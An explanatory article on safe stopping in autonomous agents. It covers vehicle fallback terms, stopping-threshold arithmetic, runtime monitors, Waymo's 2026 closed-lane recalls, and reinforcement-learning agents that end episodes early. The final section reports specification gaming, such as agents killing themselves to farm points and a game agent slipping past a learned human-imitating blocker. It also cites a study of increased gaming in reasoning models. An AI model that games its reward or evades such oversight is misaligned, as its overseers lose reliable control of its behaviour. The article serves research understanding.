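# Safe stopping and minimal-risk fallback in autonomous agents

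## What a safe stop is

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses its own actions while it carries out a task. It will eventually meet a situation it cannot handle safely, such as a sensor failure or fog, and the usual response is to stop. The consequences of stopping vary widely. When a program that plays a video game loses its last life, the simulator starts a new game and the old one no longer matters. A driverless car that halts in the middle lane of a motorway still has people inside it and traffic coming up behind.

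Safety engineers have one set of terms for the way the car stops, and machine-learning researchers have another for the way the game stops. Anyone who trains an agent in simulation and then deploys it in a machine needs both sets.

### Safe states, and systems that have none

A *safe state* is a condition in which a system can remain without unacceptable risk. The car industry uses the definition in ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. FAME's *Safe state* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary of automated driving, gives that definition as an operating mode, in case of a failure, "without an unreasonable level of risk". The definition limits the level of risk, so a state does not qualify merely because it is better than the alternatives.

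Engineers call a system *fail-safe* if it is designed to enter a safe state when it fails, often by shutting down. For example, a railway signal's circuit is designed so that a broken wire or a loss of power leaves the signal at red, which at worst delays a train. Red is safe partly because of how the rest of the railway works. Drivers brake when they see it, and another signal behind the stopped train holds the next one back.

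An airliner at cruising height has no such state, because it can't be shut down in flight. After an engine or a flight computer fails, the remaining ones have to keep the aircraft flying until it reaches a runway. Its designers therefore make it *fail-operational*, meaning it keeps working after a failure, perhaps at reduced performance.

Writers on automated driving use these terms loosely. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) found that recent publications and most automotive safety standards use them without defining them, and that the definitions researchers do offer are partly ambiguous. Their own taxonomy sorts systems by four criteria. It uses "fail-degraded" for what others call fail-operational systems with reduced performance, and "fail-unsafe" for systems that a fault makes unsafe.

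A driverless car falls between the signal and the airliner. It can stop, but cutting the power at motorway speed does not make it safe, because something still has to brake, steer and watch the traffic for some seconds, possibly much longer. The car as a whole can therefore be fail-safe only if some of its parts are fail-operational. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering society SAE International, gives two examples. In one, a vehicle loses its main electrical supply and uses a backup source to come to a stop. In the other, a vehicle loses a computing module and a redundant one takes over.

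### The words for a vehicle's stop

An *automated driving system* (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged. Its *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its makers designed it for. The domain can be very narrow. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 mph.

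*Fallback* is what a system does when it can no longer carry out its task safely. Who performs it in a car depends on the level of automation, which SAE International ranks from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The term automated driving system (ADS) applies from Level 3 upwards. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over, and the ADS alerts that person to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds. At Levels 4 and 5, the ADS must be able to perform the fallback itself. SAE International treats driving and fallback as distinct abilities, and a system may be able to drive without being able to perform the fallback. For example, a Level 3 car might be able to pull over where the shoulder is clear but be unable to perform the fallback where there is no shoulder.

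A fallback need not end in a stop. If a Level 3 system in a traffic jam meets a crash scene that it cannot get past, the person behind the wheel may take over and steer round it. When the ADS does have to stop the car, it performs a *minimal risk manoeuvre* (MRM) to reach a *minimal risk condition* (MRC). The two terms are easily confused, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines them separately: the MRM is a manoeuvre meant to minimise risk in traffic by stopping the vehicle in a safe condition, and the MRC is a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash".

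The distinction between the manoeuvre and the condition matters because either can go wrong without the other. A car can brake gently and signal properly but stop just beyond a blind bend, or it can lurch across two lanes and end up safely on an empty shoulder. The manoeuvre is over in seconds or minutes, but the car remains in the resulting condition until somebody intervenes.

A vehicle can be in a minimal risk condition (MRC) without being in a safe state. "Minimal" means the least risk available in the circumstances, which may still be unacceptable. If the steering is failing on a bridge with no shoulder, the best option may be to stop in the lane. A safe state requires risk to be below a limit. The EU regulation sets that limit for these vehicles by defining risk as unreasonable if it is higher than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Its definition of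 the MRC includes no such limit and requires only that risk be reduced.

The British standards body has moved towards the weaker wording. The version history in BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) begins in January 2020 with a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". From June 2020, the vehicle stops "in order to reduce" the risk. The gap between name and meaning also has practical effects. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary from a site that tracks vehicle rules, describes an SAE proposal on reporting failures under a planned UN regulation. According to the proposal's rationale, the text does not require anyone to report a vehicle that achieves its MRC in an unsafe place. UN drafters have started writing "mitigated risk condition", which is a weaker claim with the same initials. The definition of the MRC remains in dispute, and a post from the Stanford Center for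 Internet and Society (2022) called the existing one ambiguous.

### How an episode ends

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the *state* of its environment and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. For a simulated walking robot, the state might be the angles and speeds of its joints, the action a set of motor torques, and the reward the distance it has just covered. An *episode* is one run of the task, from a start state to an end.

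The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over the rest of the episode, and the quantity it tries to make large is the *return*:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ

G is the return from the present moment. The reward for the agent's next action is r₁, the reward for the action after that is r₂, and the last reward before the episode ends is rₙ, so n is the number of steps remaining. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, the third reward in the sum is multiplied by 0.81. Some actions end the episode, so the agent influences n as well as the individual rewards. Whether it learns to prefer short or long episodes depends on the signs of those rewards.

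An episode can end by *termination* or *truncation*, which look identical to an outside observer. Termination is an ending defined by the task, such as a robot falling over, after which no further reward counts. Truncation is a cutoff imposed from outside the task, typically by a time limit, although the task could have continued.

Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright, with γ = 0.9, and the episode ends after three steps. The discounted sum is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If the robot fell, that is the whole return. If time ran out when the robot could have kept walking forever, the full return would have been 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and the time limit cut off the other 7.29. A learning algorithm that treats both endings as falls will underestimate the value of the robot's state when time ran out. Careful implementations therefore add an estimate of the missing reward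 after a time limit (truncation) and add nothing after a fall (termination).

The *reset* then returns the environment to a start state for the next episode. In a simulator, this usually takes one function call.

By convention, rewards after termination count as zero. This is accurate for a video game, because a finished game has no further effects that matter. For the car on the motorway, the terms after rₙ exist even if they are left out, since every further minute at rest carries some chance that another vehicle will hit it. A designer who trains a driving agent with "stopped" as a terminal state therefore ignores this risk, unless the final reward includes an estimate of it.

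### The parts of a stop

A stop has five parts, in this order: a trigger, an available fallback, a manoeuvre, a resting state and an exit.

The trigger is whatever starts the stop. For vehicles, BSI lists mechanical breakdown, failure of the driving system, departure from the ODD, and a human driver who does not respond to a request to take over. The trigger often comes from a *runtime monitor*, a component that watches a system in operation and starts a fallback when the system violates a condition. Some violations do not require a stop. SAE International describes a motorway system whose ODD requires visible lane lines. The system continues through a short stretch of faded lines with the help of a map or the vehicle ahead, and asks the human to take over only when the lines disappear for longer. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which adds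 rules for cars that park themselves, similarly allows a car that only seems to have left its permitted area, because of a brief positioning error, to continue once it has confirmed its location. If the car detects that it has been damaged, it must go straight to the MRC.

A *false stop* is a stop made when continuing would have been safe. In an example from SAE International, a driverless vehicle halts before an object that looks too big to drive over. A remote assistant, looking through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag.

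Once a stop is triggered, the agent can use only the fallback available at that moment, which depends on which components still work and on the surroundings, such as a free shoulder. If the failure has disabled the ADS altogether, the vehicle may still have what SAE International calls a failure mitigation strategy, a cruder function separate from the ADS that brings the vehicle to a controlled stop in its path. Software agents also have fallbacks if someone built them in. A language-model agent that issues commands may have a *quit action*, which lets it end its task without completing it. It may also practise *abstention*, declining an action or a part of the task that may be harmful or is underspecified, and carry on with the rest.

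The standards describe the manoeuvre more closely than any other part of a safe stop. ISO (2024) has published a classification of MRMs, starting with the straight stop and the stop in lane. BSI says the MRM standards cover the period from the start of the manoeuvre until the vehicle reaches its MRC, but not the detection of failures or the decision to begin. The right manoeuvre depends on the fault and the place. BSI suggests that a car on a fast road with a minor sensor fault should move to the hard shoulder and slow gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser range sensor) should stop immediately. SAE International allows an ADS to leave its ODD temporarily during fallback, and notes that the system may have to work with limits on its speed and steering. The vehicle may therefore be doing its most delicate driving with reduced abilities, in conditions it was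 not designed for.

Under proposed UN guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a vehicle in a minimal risk condition (MRC) should be fully stopped with the parking brake on, and perhaps with hazard lights flashing. It could be in the lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot. All of these count as an MRC, though few drivers would consider a live lane as good a place to wait as a parking spot. A software agent also leaves its work in some state when it stops. If it quits halfway through moving a set of files, some will be in the old folder and some in the new.

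The exit is how the stop ends, and it is where the game and the car differ most. The game needs a reset, while the car needs somebody to decide that it may move again, or to fetch it. Under the 2022 EU regulation, an operator, on board or remote, may ask a vehicle at a standstill after an MRM to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h, using whatever capability it has left. The ADS still does the driving. The 2026 amendment provides a simpler exit for self-parking cars, in which a driver gets in, switches to manual mode and drives off.

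## Deciding when to stop

An agent can usually only estimate the risk of its next move, so its designers have to decide how high that estimate may go before the agent stops. The right threshold depends on the consequences of stopping as well as the consequences of an accident.

### The stopping threshold

Take a single decision. If the agent continues, it gains a value V, but with probability p it causes harm of size H. If it stops, it pays a cost S, which covers everything bad about the stop, from lost time to the chance that another vehicle runs into the stationary one. With all three amounts in the same unit, continuing is worth V − pH on average and stopping is worth −S. Stopping is therefore better when

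pH > V + S

and the threshold probability, p*, is

p* = (V + S)/H

Suppose V = 1 and H = 1000. If S = 1, the threshold is 2/1000 = 0.002, so the agent should stop once the risk passes 1 in 500. If S = 50, the threshold is 51/1000 = 0.051, or about 1 in 20. The hazard is the same in both cases, but the agent with the larger S should accept about 25 times as much risk before it stops.

An agent designed with the wrong S will therefore stop at the wrong times. Suppose a designer sets S = 1 for a car that actually loses 50 by stopping, and the car estimates a risk of 0.01. Because 0.01 is above the threshold of 0.002, the car stops and loses 50. Continuing would have lost 9 on average (1 − 0.01 × 1000). Training in a simulator where resets carry no penalty makes the error slightly larger, because S is then 0 and the threshold drops to 0.001.

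If V + S is greater than H, the threshold is above 1, so stopping is not justified at any level of risk. This is the case for an airliner in mid-flight, because shutting it down would be as bad as any crash the shutdown might prevent.

The harm H is probably the hardest quantity to set, because it puts injuries and late arrivals on one scale. The stopping threshold is inversely proportional to H, so if two engineers' estimates of H differ by a factor of ten, their thresholds will too. The rule also uses only averages, so a designer who wants extra protection against rare disasters has to add it, for instance by raising H.

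### False stops and base rates

The agent doesn't observe p directly. It gets an alarm from a detector and has to work out how likely harm is, given the alarm. Suppose that a hazard is present in 1 of every 10,000 decisions, and that the detector catches 99% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe situations. A million decisions then divide up as follows:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
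|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Safe | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are warranted. If the agent stops at every alarm, about 99 of every 100 stops are unnecessary, even though the detector is right 99% of the time. Safe situations are so much more common than hazards that even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than real detections.

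The detector can still be useful, because an alarm raises the probability of a hazard from 0.0001 to 0.0098. If every hazard leads to harm when the agent continues, 0.0098 is above the stopping threshold for the agent that loses little by stopping (0.002) and below the threshold for the agent that loses more (0.051). The first agent should stop at every alarm, which over the million decisions leaves it about 79,000 units better off than ignoring the detector. The same policy would leave the second agent about 416,000 units worse off, so it should either ignore the alarm or look for better evidence.

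To make the alarm worth acting on at S = 50, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.18%. Raising the detection rate would barely help. Even a perfect detector would catch only one more hazard per million decisions, and the 9,999 false alarms would remain.

### Deciding repeatedly

A car faces this decision many times a minute, and continuing now usually leaves it free to stop later. Mathematicians call the choice of the best moment *optimal stopping*. Let W(b) be the best average result open to an agent whose present information is b. Then

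W(b) = max{ −S, V − pH + (1 − p) · E[W(b′)] }

The first term is the result of stopping now. The second is the result of continuing, which is the gain V, minus the expected harm, plus whatever the agent can still achieve at the next decision if no harm has occurred. b′ is the information the agent will have by then, and E is the average over its possible values. All the quantities can change from one step to the next.

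Looking ahead can move the threshold in either direction. If a coolant leak will force a car to stop within minutes anyway, continuing only postpones S. S therefore almost drops out of the comparison, and the car should stop once pH exceeds V. With S = 50, the threshold falls from 0.051 to about 0.001. If instead S is 50 here but only 1 at an exit a little way ahead, the car should drive on to the exit as long as the risk on the way is below about 0.05.

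The car can also slow down to learn more. Suppose that after an alarm it slows and takes a second, independent reading with the same error rates. If the second reading is also an alarm, the probability of a hazard rises to about 0.5, and the car should stop whether S is 1 or 50. If the second reading is clear, as about 98% will be, the probability returns to 0.0001 and the car can go on. On average, taking the second reading does better than the best immediate choice by about 1.9 units when S = 1 and by 8.7 when S = 50, before subtracting any loss from slowing down.

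These gains depend heavily on the two readings being independent. Two frames from one camera in the same fog are likely to share the same error, in which case the second adds almost no information. Slowing down is also risky on a motorway, where the drivers behind may not expect it.

### Asking for help

An agent that can contact somebody can ask for help instead of continuing or stopping. If the helper can tell for certain whether a hazard is real, the agent stops when it is and continues when it is not. Asking is then worth (1 − p)V − pS − A on average, where A is the loss from asking, including the wait. Asking beats continuing when p is above A/(H − V − S), and it beats stopping when p is below 1 − A/(V + S). Help is worth most to agents that lose a lot by stopping. With A = 2 and S = 50, the agent should ask at any risk between about 0.002 and 0.96. With A = 2 and S = 1, it should never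 ask, because the loss from asking equals the loss from stopping plus the lost value.

Real helpers take time to respond and make mistakes. If a remote operator takes ten seconds to answer, a car at 100 km/h travels nearly 280 metres in that time. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026), a news report on Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, noted that remote assistance is not always enough when conditions change suddenly on fast roads.

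The calculation also assumes that the agent knows p. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) studies an agent that has to learn what is dangerous as it goes. In each round, the agent receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe in that round. The agent tries to maximise the product of its payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. Learning theorists more often add payoffs up. By that measure, an agent with a payoff of 0.999 in each of 1,000 rounds scores 999 out of 1,000, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is only about 37%.

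Standard learning algorithms find good actions by trying bad ones as well, which is unsafe when a single mistake can be irreparable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell instead let the agent transfer knowledge between similar inputs. They assume that taking the mentor's action for one input on a different input causes a loss at most proportional to the distance between the two. They measure the agent's *regret*, the amount by which its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls short of the mentor's.

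The paper's first result is that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking the mentor for help in a fixed share of rounds, however long it runs, or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The main result is an algorithm for mentors whose behaviour belongs to a class simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable. As the number of rounds grows, the algorithm's regret and the share of rounds in which it asks for help both shrink towards zero. It asks when it has never seen the mentor take the action it is considering on a similar input.

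The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor learns to be reckless. It also applies to long runs and allows the agent to ask many questions early on. After asking, the agent has to wait for an answer before it acts, which suits a warehouse robot that can wait in an aisle much better than a car on a motorway.

### What triggers a stop

*Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM), from a failed power supply to flash ice. The runtime monitors that catch such problems mostly check for a fault, an exit from the operational design domain (ODD), an unfamiliar input or a disagreement between components.

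Fault monitors measure things like voltage, temperature and whether each component still sends its messages on time. Engineers set the time limit for raising an alarm according to how long the machine can run with the fault before it becomes dangerous. If a sensor should report every 20 milliseconds and the monitor treats it as failed after three missed reports, a car at 30 metres per second travels 1.8 metres before the alarm. A shorter limit would catch the fault sooner, but a single lost message could then cause a stop. Fault monitors tend to miss components that work but give wrong information, such as a camera with mud on its lens that still sends well-formed images on time.

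To check the ODD, the monitor compares the car's position, the weather, the visibility and the state of the road with limits set by the car's makers. They usually add a margin, and a delay so that a momentary lapse does not cause a stop. The motorway system, for example, drives on through a short stretch of faded lane lines. This kind of monitor fails when the car cannot observe the condition that matters. Infobae explained that driverless taxis rely on detailed maps that their makers prepare in advance, and that sudden roadworks can make the map differ from the road. A car can then be in a closed lane while its map shows it well inside its permitted area.

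An *out-of-distribution* input is one unlike the data on which engineers trained the system. The monitor scores how unusual the current input is, and the hard part is deciding what score is too high. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), Xu, Nguyen and colleagues set this limit for robot arms that had learned tasks from demonstrations. They turned the controller's inputs and outputs into a single score and used a statistical method called *conformal prediction* to set the limit from successful runs alone. In the method's simplest form, an engineer records the highest score in each of 99 successful runs and takes the 95th smallest of these as the limit. A new successful run then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it, if conditions have not changed. Xu and colleagues let the limit vary during a task, because a score that is normal while the arm is reaching may be abnormal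 while it is gripping.

The 5% guarantee limits false alarms, not missed failures. Most alarms can still be false when failures are rare. If 1 run in 1,000 fails, and the monitor catches every failure but also raises an alarm on 5% of successful runs, only about 2% of its alarms are warranted. Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of danger. A strangely painted van is harmless, while a child about to run out from behind a parked car can be part of a very familiar scene. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) targets failure more directly, by training a detector on the internal activity of models that turn camera images and verbal instructions into robot movements. The detector learned from both successful and failed runs and was tested on tasks it had not been trained on. This approach needs examples of failure, which are easy to collect with a robot arm and a plastic cup but not with cars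 on a motorway.

Disagreement monitors compare two estimates of the same quantity, such as a camera's and a lidar's estimates of the distance to an obstacle. Engineers choose how large the gap must be, and how long it must last, before the monitor raises an alarm. With two independent detectors like the one in the table above, stopping only when both raise an alarm would cut false alarms from 1% to 0.01%, but it would also lower detection from 99% to 98%. Stopping when either raises an alarm would catch nearly every hazard but almost double the false alarms. In practice, detectors are seldom independent. Two networks trained on the same images may both miss the same unusual barrier, so their agreement can give false confidence.

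A monitor can also compare a single controller's plans over time. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) checks whether a robot's successive plans are consistent with one another. Because a robot can consistently pursue a wrong plan, the paper adds a second monitor, a vision-language model that judges whether the robot is making progress on the task.

An agent may correctly detect a reason to stop and still fail to stop properly. Waymo recalled its cars' software in May 2026 because a car on a faster road might slow but not stop after detecting a lane too flooded to cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator. In another case that month, reported in Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Waymo recognised a police officer's signal at a junction and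 halted. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from view. When the junction ahead cleared, the car set off without permission and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. The system did not keep following the officer's instruction while it could not see him.

### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

In 2026, Waymo's cars also drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. The company had begun offering driverless taxi rides on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed on 17 June, describes 13 such incidents. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to recognize closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area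 drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo through a construction zone that month. He told CBS News that he saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and the car sped up (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Police chased the car until it left the highway and entered a residential neighbourhood.

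Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and on 8 June its safety board decided on a recall covering 3,871 vehicles. The company told NHTSA that the driving system had failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. If the system fails to recognise the zone, its estimate of p is far too low and the trigger never fires. If it puts too much weight on other hazards, it may detect the cones and still cross them because it rates another danger as worse. A better cone detector would fix only the recognition failure. Waymo did not report how many of the 13 entries were due to each cause.

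The remedy addressed both. According to the version of the filing that NHTSA received on 2 July, new software improved the recognition of construction zones and ranked them more appropriately against other hazards. It also made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one, giving it time to gather more evidence. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures and to allow more remote assistance if a car entered one anyway. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the new software. But the slowdown works only if the car already suspects that it is in a construction zone, so it doesn't help when the car mistakes a closed lane for an open one.

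The incursions resumed in the autumn, and Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a *traffic break*, in which patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back from a hazard ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). An officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo to slow it down (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

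On 6 November, Waymo adjusted where its cars could drive to reduce their exposure to closed lanes. On 9 November, three more cars drove into lanes that crews had marked off with cones.

On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any freeway in the state. A DMV spokesman called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the vehicles had repeatedly entered zones where people were working (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The DMV told CBS News that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after the corrections that followed similar incidents in May. It will lift the order once Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

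Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides the same day in all five areas where it offered them, including those outside California. It replied that the encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions and, according to Potter, called them "largely isolated incidents". It said it was working with the state to resume freeway service and would continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

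On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. Rivers puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, apparently the whole fleet. Waymo had completed the software update for directed traffic on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. At the end of November, when Rivers wrote, it was still working on a permanent remedy for closed lanes.

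Waymo reported 11 entries into closed lanes from October onwards. None led to a collision, but this is limited evidence that such entries are safe. If the entries were alike and independent, the record would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a collision risk as high as 24% per entry. The true risk may be far lower, but 11 cases are too few to show that. Waymo serves over half a million trips a week on surface streets, but the reports don't include the number of closed lanes its cars met on freeways, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often the trigger failed.

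Waymo's suspension of freeway rides is itself a decision to stop, made for a whole fleet. Its earlier corrections relied partly on each car recognising a closure when it met one. Keeping cars off freeways removes the need to recognise closures there, but it also loses Waymo business. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) reports that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed the suspension but noted that Waymo needs freeways to serve airports, which he called "a huge fraction of the value they can unlock".

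## How reinforcement-learning agents learn to end episodes early

An agent that loses little by stopping should stop even when the risk is low, and in most simulators it loses nothing by stopping. A reinforcement-learning agent can learn to take advantage of this without being programmed to. If each step carries a penalty and some event ends the episode, the agent will eventually find that event by trial and error and may learn to cause it, even if it is a crash.

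### A pit and a goal

Suppose a simulated robot receives a reward of −1 for every step. Reaching a goal 20 steps away adds 10 and ends the episode. Falling into a pit 2 steps away subtracts 5 and also ends the episode. Without discounting, walking to the goal gives a return of −20 + 10 = −10, and walking into the pit gives −2 − 5 = −7. The robot learns to walk into the pit. The learning algorithm is working correctly, since −7 is the highest return available.

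Raising the penalty for the pit above 8 would make the agent walk to the goal instead. The goal is 18 steps farther away than the pit, and the prize makes up for only 10 of those steps.

Now suppose the designer adds 2 to every step's reward, so that a step earns 1 instead of costing 1. The goal then returns 30 and the pit −3. But if the episode has a limit of 100 steps, wandering until time runs out returns 100, so the robot learns to wander. A robot that could see a clock would do better by wandering for 80 steps and then walking to the goal, arriving on the last step with a return of 110.

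For a step reward of r, the goal returns 20r + 10, the pit 2r − 5 and loitering 100r. The goal has the highest return only if r is between about −0.83 and 0.125. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the upper bound falls to about 0.01. A designer who picks the step reward by intuition can easily set it too low or too high.

### Why adding a constant changes the task

Adding a constant c to every reward adds c × n to the undiscounted return of an episode of n steps. If all episodes have the same length, every policy gains the same amount, so their ranking does not change. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) states that the constant is harmless if, from each state, all possible runs have the same length. Tasks that never end and tasks with a fixed number of steps meet this condition. The robot's task does not, because the robot's actions affect how many steps an episode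 lasts.

In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward raises the discounted return by c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ), whatever the agent does. With c = 2 and γ = 0.9, the increase is 20. *Reward Centering* (2024) uses this to improve learning in such tasks by subtracting the average reward from each reward. The paper warns against doing the same in tasks with episodes. If every step towards a goal carries the same penalty, the best policy is to arrive as soon as possible. After centring, all the rewards are zero, so every policy is equally good, including never arriving.

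Discounting weakens the effect of the constant without removing it. In an episode of n steps, the constant adds c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), which still depends on n but levels off as n grows. With c = 2 and γ = 0.9, it adds 3.8 over 2 steps, 17.6 over 20 and almost exactly 20 over 100, so the robot gains little by loitering. In general, if each step earns r and the goal pays g, going straight to the goal beats loitering forever when

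g > γr/(1 − γ)

The right-hand side is the value of the step rewards that the robot gives up by finishing. With r = 1 and g = 10, it is 9 at γ = 0.9, which is less than g, so the robot goes to the goal. At γ = 0.99 it is 99, so the robot loiters. A designer can therefore cause loitering just by raising γ, which gives future rewards more weight.

Even with discounting, the robot that loses 1 per step gets a higher return from the pit than from the goal. At γ = 0.9, the return is about −7.4 for the goal and −6.4 for the pit. The penalty needed to reverse the choice falls from 8 to about 6.1, because discounting also gives less weight to the long walk.

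### Death as zero reward

Whether an agent seeks or avoids its own death can depend only on whether its rewards are positive or negative. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved this in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* for idealised agents related to AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any computable environment. They define death as the point at which the environment stops sending the agent observations and rewards. They show that an agent that maximises its expected return behaves exactly as if death were a state it can never leave, with a reward of zero at every later step.

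The agent avoids certain death if all rewards are zero or positive, and seeks death if all rewards are negative. Dying is worth exactly 0. When rewards are zero or positive, at least one other action is worth more than 0, so the agent chooses that action or a better one. When rewards are negative, every way of staying alive is worth less than 0, so dying is best. Shifting the range of rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore changes death from the worst outcome to the best.

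The result assumes that the agent knows its environment exactly, rewards are bounded, the fatal action always kills the agent immediately, and at least one action has a value other than zero. It does not cover rewards of mixed sign, such as the robot's, where the answer depends on the distances and amounts. Martin and colleagues also caution that their agents are incomputable and that real agents may behave differently.

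An agent that has to learn its environment may misjudge its risk of dying. The theoretical agent AIXI learns only from steps it has survived, so its estimated probability of dying on the path it follows shrinks towards zero, whatever the true risk. A simulated agent avoids this problem because it can be reset after each death and learn from it.

Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a tripwire, so that an agent capable enough to destroy itself would do so before it became a threat to people. They concede that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to self-destruct would be hard. In their model, the agent has no reason to choose a harmless way to die, because it assigns zero value to whatever happens afterwards.

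### Agents that die on purpose in games

The best-known case comes from the Atari game Road Runner, where an agent learned to kill itself in level 1. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) explain in *Trial without Error* that dying at a precise moment sends the agent back to repeat part of level 1, where it earns more points than on level 2, which takes a long time to master. They credit the discovery to a 2016 paper on exploration by Bellemare and colleagues. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a widely copied list of agents that satisfied their stated objective but not its purpose, cites *Trial without Error* but gives a different reason, that the agent "kills itself at the end of level 1 to avoid losing in level 2".

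The two behaviors need different diagnoses because the robot enters the pit to stop losing points, whereas the Road Runner agent dies so that it can keep collecting them. When the agent dies, it loses a life but can continue scoring, because the game resets in the middle of play without further penalty.

Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent these deaths. A person watched the agent for about four and a half hours and blocked fatal moves, and a neural network then learned to imitate the blocking. After 16 million frames, the agent found a way to evade the blocking by running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for its pursuer, the Coyote. This position looked unlike the network's training examples. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the training labels and retrained the network, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per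 frame. Agents without oversight died at a rate of 0.005 per frame.

Other game-playing programs have used lost lives in similar ways. One case on the list comes from a 2013 paper by Murphy, whose program PlayFun died deliberately in Bubble Bobble because the game then moved its character to the restart position. In Tetris, the same program loitered by pausing the game indefinitely to avoid losing. In a 2018 paper by Chrabaszcz and colleagues, an evolved player of Q\*bert lured an opponent into following it off a cliff. This earned it enough points for an extra life, so it could repeat the move forever.

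A boat-racing agent described by Amodei and Clark in 2016 resembles the robot with positive step rewards. Its designers rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course of the game Coast Runners. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) recounts that the agent learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race. People collected these cases because they were striking, so the cases show that the behaviour occurs but not how often.

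*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open language models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and found that the training raised the rate of specification gaming by 32% to 170%. None of the paper's eight settings rewards a model for finishing early, so the results don't show whether models learn to do that.

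In principle, a length penalty could affect a language model the same way the step penalty affects the robot. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and every 1,000 words of reasoning reduces the reward by 0.2. If solving a hard problem takes 4,000 words and succeeds 60% of the time, the expected reward is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. An immediate guess that is right 5% of the time has an expected reward of 0.05, so training would favour the guess.

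### Learned rewards and the unnoticed zero

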